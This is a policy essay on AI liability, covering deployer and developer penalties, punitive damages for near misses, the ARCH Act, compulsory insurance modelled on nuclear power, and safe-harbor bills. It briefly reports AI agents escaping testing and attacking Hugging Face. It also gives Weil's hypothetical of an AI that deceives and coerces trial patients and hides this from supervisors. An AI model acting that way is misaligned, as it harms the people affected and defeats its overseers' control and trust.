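In an appendix, Tsoy also makes the developer liable. If the law only moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and safety and profits stay the same. New liability on top of the old encourages training by making preventable accidents more expensive, but it also discourages training by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

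### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not directly modeling competition and bargaining. The costs alone seem enough to explain it. In the first model, each point becomes more expensive as the deployer adds more, so the deployer adds 25 points whether it receives a good model or a bad one. Without a rule, a developer that cuts back ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor protects the developer from part of that loss.

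In Tsoy's model, deployers always bring the product up to their target, so a lower floor gives the developer no extra protection. The same would be true with only one deployer. Bargaining doesn't prevent backfiring in the first model.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the safeguard. A travel agency can probably buy more examples of good answers about cancellations at a steady price. The Fast Company article describes a harder case, a company that adapts a general model to summarize doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries and have people review them, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the original model. Making up for the developer's poor work would quickly become expensive, as in the first economic model, or might be impossible. Neither paper uses data on how real deployers respond.

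Tsoy's results also depend on leaving out three problems that matter for penalties:

- **Catastrophic harm.** Errors in the model become steadily rarer with more training, but the risk of a single disaster may not follow that pattern.
- **Imperfect enforcement.** Every company meets the minimum, as if violators were certain to pay a large fine.
- **Audits that fail.** Auditors measure safety correctly. In practice a company could train its model to do well on the audit's questions and still have accidents elsewhere.

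### Where to put the penalty

Both models support a standard for the finished product that is clearly higher than what companies already achieve, but they differ on the risk of setting it too low. In Tsoy's model, a low standard for deployers is useless but harmless, so a legislature could start low and raise it later. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a low standard for deployers alone can reduce safety, which is a reason not to start low unless developers have duties too. A regulator that can't tell which model is more accurate should bind both the developer and the deployer. A separate minimum for the developer can prevent the loss of safety in Laufer and colleagues' model, and it is harmless in Tsoy's unless it is strict enough to drive the developer out of the market.

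According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act already sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, companies that build systems with them, and deployers. A company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider has to cooperate. This makes it harder for either company to leave all the work to the other, although the duties may still be too weak to raise safety.

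For damages, as distinct from minimum standards, it matters little which company the injured person sues if Tsoy is right that developers pass liability on through their fees, provided that the companies can pay and can negotiate over safety. But a small deployer may be unable to pay and has little bargaining power over a developer with thousands of customers. Those are reasons to make the developer liable for weaknesses in the model itself, and the deployer liable for what it changed or failed to check.

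Penalties on deployers can also change how much they use AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a US rule that makes doctors liable if they treat a disadvantaged patient inappropriately after relying on a tool that works less well for such patients. As the liability rises, doctors can go from overusing the tool to underusing it, and then to overusing it again, because the developer also changes the tool's accuracy. At some levels of liability, the rule reduces access to useful AI for the patients it is meant to protect.

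Neither of the two main economic models covers products that a developer sells directly to the public, such as ChatGPT, or AI models that escape during testing. No deployer was involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so only the developer could be penalized for poor isolation.

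## Strict liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm, with nuclear power as the precedent

Moving liability from a deployer to a developer does little good if the harm exceeds everything the developer owns. A company can't lose more than it owns, so if a loss would already bankrupt it, the possibility of a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Shavell's work is the standard account of the problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) applies it to start-ups that have very little capital but sell AI legal advice to thousands of people.

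### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million. The table compares what three safeguards are worth to the public and to the developer, assuming courts always make the developer pay as much as it can.

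| Safeguard | Expected harm avoided | Expected saving for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the $1 trillion harm | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Limits that harm to $100 billion | $9 billion | Nothing |
| Halves a 1 percent chance of a separate $20 billion accident | $100 million | $100 million |

Damages work as intended for the $20 billion accident but not for the trillion-dollar one, because the developer can't pay more than $50 billion. Multiplying the award by 1/p doesn't raise that limit. In the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or two million.

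Some companies do seem to behave this way. Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including economist Judson Boomhower's study of a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover for cleanup costs. Some small producers left the industry, and environmental outcomes improved.

Trout also examined which AI developers could have paid $20 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI would have needed more money from its investors. Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem at that scale. But none of these companies had $1 trillion in net assets, so the problem remains for the largest harms.

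### Weil's proposal: punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. Developers would then pay before a catastrophe, since a bankrupt company could not pay $1 trillion in damages afterward.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 patients receives another $20 million. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a real case of this kind, because the agents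 that escaped their developer's control and broke into another company could have done far more damage.

Weil gives a general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model.
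- CP is this victim's own loss.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how closely the uninsurable risk follows this kind of injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only a tenth.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

Suppose deception, with an EP of 1, injured half of the patients, and ordinary dosing errors, with an EP of 0.2, injured the other half. The average EP is 0.6, so each patient injured by deception receives about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The developer still pays $2 billion in total, but most of it is for the deception, which suggests a larger danger.

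In the example, a near miss is certain. If the developer thinks the chance is only 10 percent, $2 billion in punitive damages has an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the risk it is creating. The award would have to be $20 billion to close that gap. If the chance were below 4 percent, the award would have to exceed $50 billion, and the developer in the table would be judgment-proof again.

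Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are rare. In replies to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that developers might eliminate the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. He relies on the EP term to limit this problem, so someone has to measure that term well.

Current American law doesn't allow most of this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI system could seldom prove. The award in the example is also 200 times the patients' losses, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the loss would be constitutional. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim much more. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages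 to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk in Weil's catastrophe is outside the case. A legislature could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional limits.

The jury would also need to estimate the risk. If it chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on an estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he says juries' estimates can be quite inaccurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. It's hard to know whether they would be, since experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten.

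### The ARCH Act

Weil would also hold developers strictly liable, because under negligence a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and "don't build the model" doesn't count as one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislators that would class frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like the use of explosives. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

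- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

The bill covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of such harm. It uses California's computing threshold but not its revenue threshold.

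A developer couldn't defend itself by showing that it had been careful, or that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It could still argue that its model didn't cause the harm or that its contribution was too remote. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each could owe the full amount and then seek a share from the others. Deployers, cloud companies, universities and users would be exempt from this act but not from other laws.

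Anyone who suffered catastrophic harm could sue, alone or in a class action, and a user agreement couldn't force them into arbitration or limit what they recover. The state's attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit for harm to critical infrastructure.

The bill would also void any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute says in its two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that developers use such contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or fix the model. But liability insurance is also a contract to cover someone else's liability, and the bill has no exception for insurers. A court could therefore read the clause as banning liability insurance, though the institute presumably didn't intend that.

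The thresholds may also cover more than single disasters, because a developer can reach 100 deaths through one event or through the combined effect of all its models over 12 months. If lawyers could prove that a popular chatbot had caused 100 separate suicides in a year, its developer would be strictly liable for all of them. A family's right to sue under the act could therefore depend on how many other people had died.

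The bill doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because it doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm would be liable for all of it but could pay only 5 percent. For harms the developer can afford, strict liability has a stronger effect. Weil argues that negligence requires only well-established precautions, whereas a strictly liable developer has a reason to invent better ones.

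Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off overall if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection seems stronger for everyday injuries, which health insurance often covers, than for a catastrophe that ordinary policies exclude.

### How compulsory insurance could make developers safer

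Compulsory insurance can make a company pay every year for the risk of an accident whose damages it could never pay in full. Suppose a small developer is worth $5 billion and has a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $20 billion accident. Because it can lose only $5 billion, halving that chance saves it an expected $25 million a year. If the law requires it to insure the full $20 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $200 million a year. Halving the risk would then save it $100 million a year, which equals the expected reduction in harm.

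This works only if the insurer can see the safeguard and lowers the premium for it. If the insurer charges every developer the same, installing the safeguard saves the developer nothing, and the insurance has removed even the $25 million incentive to install it. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

Trout argues that insurers can do enough to outweigh moral hazard only if a company's incentives are already flawed and the insurer can correct them by inspecting the company, pricing its risk, paying for safety research or refusing to cover it. Insurers have sometimes made incentives worse by underpricing risks to win customers, or by helping customers avoid liability through token compliance and hiding information.

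Trout expects insurance to help most with large accidents that injure people other than a company's customers, because customers already put some pressure on companies not to harm them. One of Trout's examples, from December 2025, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. OpenAI's models did something similar seven months later.

Trout concludes that insurers could reduce the risk from frontier AI considerably but probably won't unless governments intervene. Trout recommends a law that would make the few leading developers insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialized mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The law would also bar a developer from using a pure captive, an insurance company that it owns, because no outsider would then judge its safeguards. A broad requirement for a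 small amount of ordinary cover would reduce risk much less, since insurers would compete for easy business and have little reason to study the worst risks.

The main limit on commercial insurance is the size of the harm. Trout puts the most that one company could insure commercially at about $20 billion, and Weil puts it at around $10 billion. Even $20 billion would cover only 2 percent of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government insure the rest and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. A developer with a 0.01 percent annual chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pay $100 million a year. Because developers would pay before any harm occurred, the fee would give them a reason to reduce the risk even if a catastrophe would bankrupt them. The government would set the fee by surveying experts,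 including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The method would have to work very well, because a developer that persuaded the government to halve its risk estimate would save $50 million a year.

### What insurers cover now, and what they would need

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage," meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the policyholder's favor, so a business whose chatbot gives a customer false information may well be covered.

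Insurers have started to add exclusions for AI. In late 2025 the insurance data company Verisk prepared standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A few insurers now sell explicit AI cover, but its terms vary. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Under the ARCH Act, developers would therefore be strictly liable for infrastructure damage that their insurance doesn't cover.

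For the market to grow, insurers would still have to share records of incidents and near misses, agree on what counts as an AI failure, and set safety standards that an auditor can check. American insurers helped do this for electricity in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of new equipment. Insurers would also need logs detailed enough to work out from them whether the developer's model or the customer's setup was at fault in an accident.

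Insurers would have to price AI coverage differently from car insurance, where past claims predict future ones. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's losses come from systems that few customers still use. Trout and colleagues would base premiums on regular tests of the current system. They also warn that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. A flaw in one model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on claims arriving at different times.

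Trout and colleagues think that, with this work done, a company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. They expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers, and larger ones to need government money. The report's 37 authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many would benefit from a bigger insurance market. But they also say insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, including a terrorist's use of a model to make a weapon.

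### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act. Utilities wouldn't build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk. The act limited the industry's liability and guaranteed some money for victims. At first, private insurers covered $60 million per accident and the government another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge on reactor owners.

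The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners currently take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, with compensation paid from layers of funding. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Private insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
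| Retrospective charge | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. The retrospective charge is unusual because owners pay it only after an accident, even one at another company's plant. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion for a competitor's accident. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full charge would take almost seven years.

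No American accident has yet drawn on the second layer of cover. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. In 2025 the average plant paid an annual premium of about $1.5 million for its $500 million of cover.

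Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, American owners would have to pay at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. Like bankruptcy, the cap gives owners less reason to prevent losses they wouldn't have to pay for.

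Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. The estimates depend heavily on how likely the largest accidents are, and too few have happened to establish that. A government that charged AI developers for catastrophic risk would have even less evidence to work with.

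### Did shared costs make reactor owners police one another?

If every owner pays for an accident at any plant, careful owners have a reason to watch careless ones. American utilities do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects and grades plants, and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives. In 1987 regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute sharply criticized the utility's management, and the utility's top executives soon left. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s.

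Price-Anderson probably wasn't the main cause. The retrospective charge was only $5 million per reactor in 1979, much less than the cost of a long shutdown, and it hadn't led utilities to create such an institute before the accident. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, emphasizes a different shared danger, that another accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against every plant. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the institute wasn't responsible for all of the improvement.

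Shared insurance has a clearer role in protecting the plants themselves. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged site, and only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells it. The utilities own this insurer, so they share the cost of a bad accident. The insurer requires its members to belong to the institute and uses the institute's grades in setting premiums. Trout recommends a similar mutual for AI.

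A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would share liability among AI developers in a similar way, by making them pay whatever a bankrupt rival can't. Each would then have a financial reason to monitor the others and to share tools that make models safer. But if a $50 billion developer caused $300 billion of harm and four rivals split the remaining $250 billion, each would owe $62.5 billion, which could bankrupt several careful companies for a rival's carelessness. Price-Anderson avoids this by capping each reactor owner's charge. Weil estimates that sharing liability would raise the largest harm the industry could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

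### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Price-Anderson Act spreads its charge over 95 reactors, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Five developers would each have to promise about $3.3 billion to match the act's $16.3 billion, which would cover less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion harm.

Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents partly because utilities wouldn't build reactors without a cap. AI developers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year without one, so capping their liability would give up some deterrence to encourage investment that is happening anyway.

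Weil thinks Price-Anderson is a reasonable model for compensating victims but a poor one for preventing AI catastrophes. His main reason is that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so detailed rules can prevent accidents even if the owner has little financial reason to worry about the worst ones. Nobody can yet write rules that would make an AI model safe no matter how capable it is, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest harms.

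Reactor owners could also cooperate more easily than AI developers can. In 1979 most utilities had a regional monopoly, so they could help another company run its plant safely without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how their models work. A mutual insurer would need independent inspectors and strict rules about what those inspectors could reveal.

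A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial reactor, and it must have the required insurance to keep that license. No American statute requires a license to train an AI model. For compulsory insurance to work, a legislature would have to forbid uninsured developers from training or releasing dangerous models, as Weil suggests. If no insurer would cover a model at a price its developer could afford, the developer would have to make it safer, find investors willing to put up the money instead, or leave it unreleased.

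## Legal protection in return for safeguards, and the record of aircraft and medical implants

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for its risks every year, whereas a safe harbor excuses a developer from paying for some of the harm it causes if it meets certain conditions. Suppose two rival developers each expect to pay $300 million a year in damages. If one gains full protection by installing a safeguard that costs $100 million a year, it is $200 million a year better off than the other.

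The effect of legal protection on safety depends on what developers must do to get it. Recent American bills have offered protection to developers that publish documents or pass a private inspection.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would make developers immune from civil suits over an AI product's errors when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer has to provide:

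- a public model card describing the training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as other companies in the industry do;
- the public model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training;
- clear documentation for professionals of known limitations, ways the product fails, and suitable uses.

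The developer can redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it has to justify each redaction in writing. It has 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update causes.

People could still sue a developer for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. They could also sue over anything outside professional use, so the act wouldn't affect a case like the Raines'. In the earlier medicine example, the user could sue the developer if she asked the chatbot about the two drugs herself, but she could sue only her doctor if the doctor asked and passed on the wrong answer.

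The act doesn't require any particular safeguard. A developer could disclose that its model has no medicine filter and often misses dangerous combinations, and still be immune. A court might call it reckless to sell such a model to doctors, but an accurate warning would make recklessness harder to prove. The act relies on professionals to read the documents and choose a safer product. A large hospital may do that, but a lawyer working alone probably won't read competing developers' training instructions.

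Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and says the disclosures would help professionals make informed choices (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The AI Futures Project advised her office on the draft and tentatively endorsed it. But VentureBeat (2025) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, listed three reservations: a company can keep its specification secret by accepting ordinary liability, 30 days may be too long in a crisis, and companies may redact too much. The first seems the most serious, because a developer with something alarming in its specification has the most reason to opt out.

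The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### California's SB 813: how immunity became evidence

California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed legal protection for companies whose AI products pass an outside inspection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes the original plan, under which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would give developers and deployers a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. If a company noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway, and one of them killed a pedestrian,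 the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

The committee objected that a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required, and called this a "check-the-box" approach to safety. It also warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, and that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because it found the standards unclear.

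McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 doesn't include the presumption either. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. A developer can pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

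The final version is close to what the state's trial lawyers wanted. They argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good industry standards, and that an injured person shouldn't lose the right to sue when the standards were poor.

Weakening the protection reduced the reward for certification but gave developers more reason to keep improving. Suppose a developer's model causes $1 billion of harm a year, and courts make an uncertified developer pay for 30 percent of it. These figures and the other percentages in the table are invented. The last column shows how much the developer would save in damages by adding a safeguard that halves the harm.

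| Legal effect of certification | Share of harm the developer pays for | Annual damages | Saved by certification | Saved by then halving the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not certified | 30% | $300 million | | $150 million |
| Evidence of care (enacted) | 25% | $250 million | $50 million | $125 million |
| Presumption of care (2025 amendment) | 10% | $100 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Complete defense (original bill) | 0% | $0 | $300 million | $0 |

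If the additional safeguard costs $100 million, the developer has a financial reason to install it in the first two cases but not in the last two.

### Illinois SB 3444: immunity for the largest harms

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham proposed protecting frontier developers from liability for catastrophes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a developer wouldn't be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a critical harm as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to contribute to the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

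In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model's risk assessments. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, danger thresholds and safeguards, and the developer could redact proprietary information. The developer had to follow the protocol before releasing the model, but immunity didn't depend on following it afterward. A developer could therefore promise to monitor its users, stop doing so after launch, and still be immune unless a court found that recklessness caused the harm.

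Large developers already had to publish similar documents under California's SB 53, and the Illinois bill treated compliance with another state's similar law as compliance with its own rules. The bill would therefore have given companies valuable legal protection for doing little more than they already did.

Under the size threshold, if a model seriously injured 99 people in a cyberattack, all of them could sue, but if it seriously injured 100, the developer could be immune from all their claims. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would instead impose strict liability once a model had caused 100 deaths. SB 3444 would also have removed the incentive for developers to prevent large accidents whose damages they could afford to pay.

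Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, said the bill offered near-total protection in return for very little. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

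In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had been silent on that provision and had supported the bill as a step toward consistent national standards. This explanation is hard to accept because publishing the documents was only a condition for immunity, so the bill would have required almost nothing without the safe harbor.

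OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, the audit bill that Illinois enacted in July. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, and BillTrack50 recorded no further action by July.

### The case for protecting known safeguards

Supporters of safe harbors argue that clear rules encourage companies to invest in safeguards. Under negligence law, a developer can spend heavily on one safeguard and still lose in court because a jury thinks it should have chosen another. A group of academics and policy experts who supported the original SB 813 wrote that independent standards would give developers legal clarity and encourage them to deal with "known, foreseeable risks."

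This argument works best when the law protects only developers that adopt a real safeguard. Without a safe harbor, the $50 million medicine filter pays for itself only if more than about 31 percent of injured users recover their full losses. If a law made chatbots with the filter immune from suits over drug errors, the filter would save the developer all of the damages it would otherwise pay, instead of 80 percent, and the threshold would fall to 25 percent.

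The difference is larger for a filter that catches fewer errors. If the filter prevents 40 percent of the harm at the same cost, a safe harbor lowers the threshold from about 63 percent to 25 percent. It can therefore lead companies to install useful but imperfect safeguards, which are common in AI. But users would still suffer $120 million of harm a year without compensation from the developer, which would have no legal reason to improve the filter.

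A legislature can limit this problem by protecting the developer only from liability for the risk that the safeguard addresses. The developer of a chatbot with a medicine filter would then still be liable if the chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide. The protection could also expire after a year or two unless the developer met an updated standard. Alternatively, compulsory insurance would make developers keep paying for the remaining risk, provided insurers lower premiums for better safeguards.

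### Small aircraft: what happened when owners couldn't sue

Congress has removed manufacturers' liability before, so economists can study how this affects safety. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. The companies blamed lawsuits, which could involve any plane they had ever built, including those from the 1930s. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA) barred most product liability suits against manufacturers over planes at least 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats.

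Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue. Their theory starts from the division of a loss L between the manufacturer, which pays a share s, and the owner, who bears the rest. If a precaution reduces the chance of an accident by d, it is worth buying when its cost is below:

owner: (1 − s) × d × L

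manufacturer: s × d × L

Suppose an accident would cost $500,000 and a $2,000 inspection makes it half a percentage point less likely. The inspection prevents $2,500 of expected loss. If the manufacturer would pay half of any loss, the owner saves only $1,250 and skips the inspection. If the owner bears the whole loss, the inspection is worth buying, but the manufacturer has no financial reason to add precautions.

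Manufacturers and users normally both adjust when the law changes, so it's hard to tell which of them caused a change in accidents. GARA avoids most of this problem because a manufacturer can do little to redesign a plane it built 18 years earlier. Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the law. They adjusted for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture.

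An aircraft's annual chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from a baseline of 0.74 percent, when its owner lost the right to sue. A separate test on planes that turned 18 after the law passed gave almost the same result. When the economists repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. The version they published in 2012 put the reduction at 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

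Owners also retired more old planes, and the share of flying done at night fell by about two-thirds, though the data on night flying covered only the first two years after the law. To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on weather, since these should involve careful and careless pilots alike. In that group, planes without manufacturer liability were more likely to have been inspected in the past year, and their pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

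The effect on serious accidents is less certain. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents clearly declined, and the estimated fall in those was implausibly large. In the published version, both minor and major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure declined. Part of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss for those who need or enjoy the flights.

Heavy liability may also have made flying more dangerous by discouraging people from replacing old planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that an aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. They attribute the aging to a 775 percent rise in liability expenses from 1976 to 1986, which they say cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. Liability probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in sales, since manufacturers also faced recessions and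 competition from used planes.

The RISE Act follows similar reasoning by leaving liability with the professional who uses the product. But a careless pilot may die in the crash, whereas a careless doctor injures a patient. Pilots also know a lot about aircraft and have mechanics to inspect their planes, while a doctor can't inspect a model for hidden faults. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and gives consumers unusually good safety information.

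GARA also left manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years, so the study doesn't show whether they would have designed new planes less carefully with immunity from the start. The RISE Act would protect an AI developer from the day it released its model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also improve it at any time, unlike the maker of an old airplane. GARA is a better precedent for limiting liability over models whose weights a developer published years ago, as the ARCH Act does after five years.

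### Medical implants: suppliers that stopped selling

Liability can also make suppliers abandon a risky product. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont's total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. It won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

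DuPont and other large companies stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. To study the effect on new devices, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of a separate wave of lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices.

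A shortage of materials seems to explain much of the decline. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. The number of implant operations didn't clearly fall. The suppliers' research on the materials didn't decline, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year, but the estimate doesn't fully account for injuries avoided because fewer risky implants reached the market.

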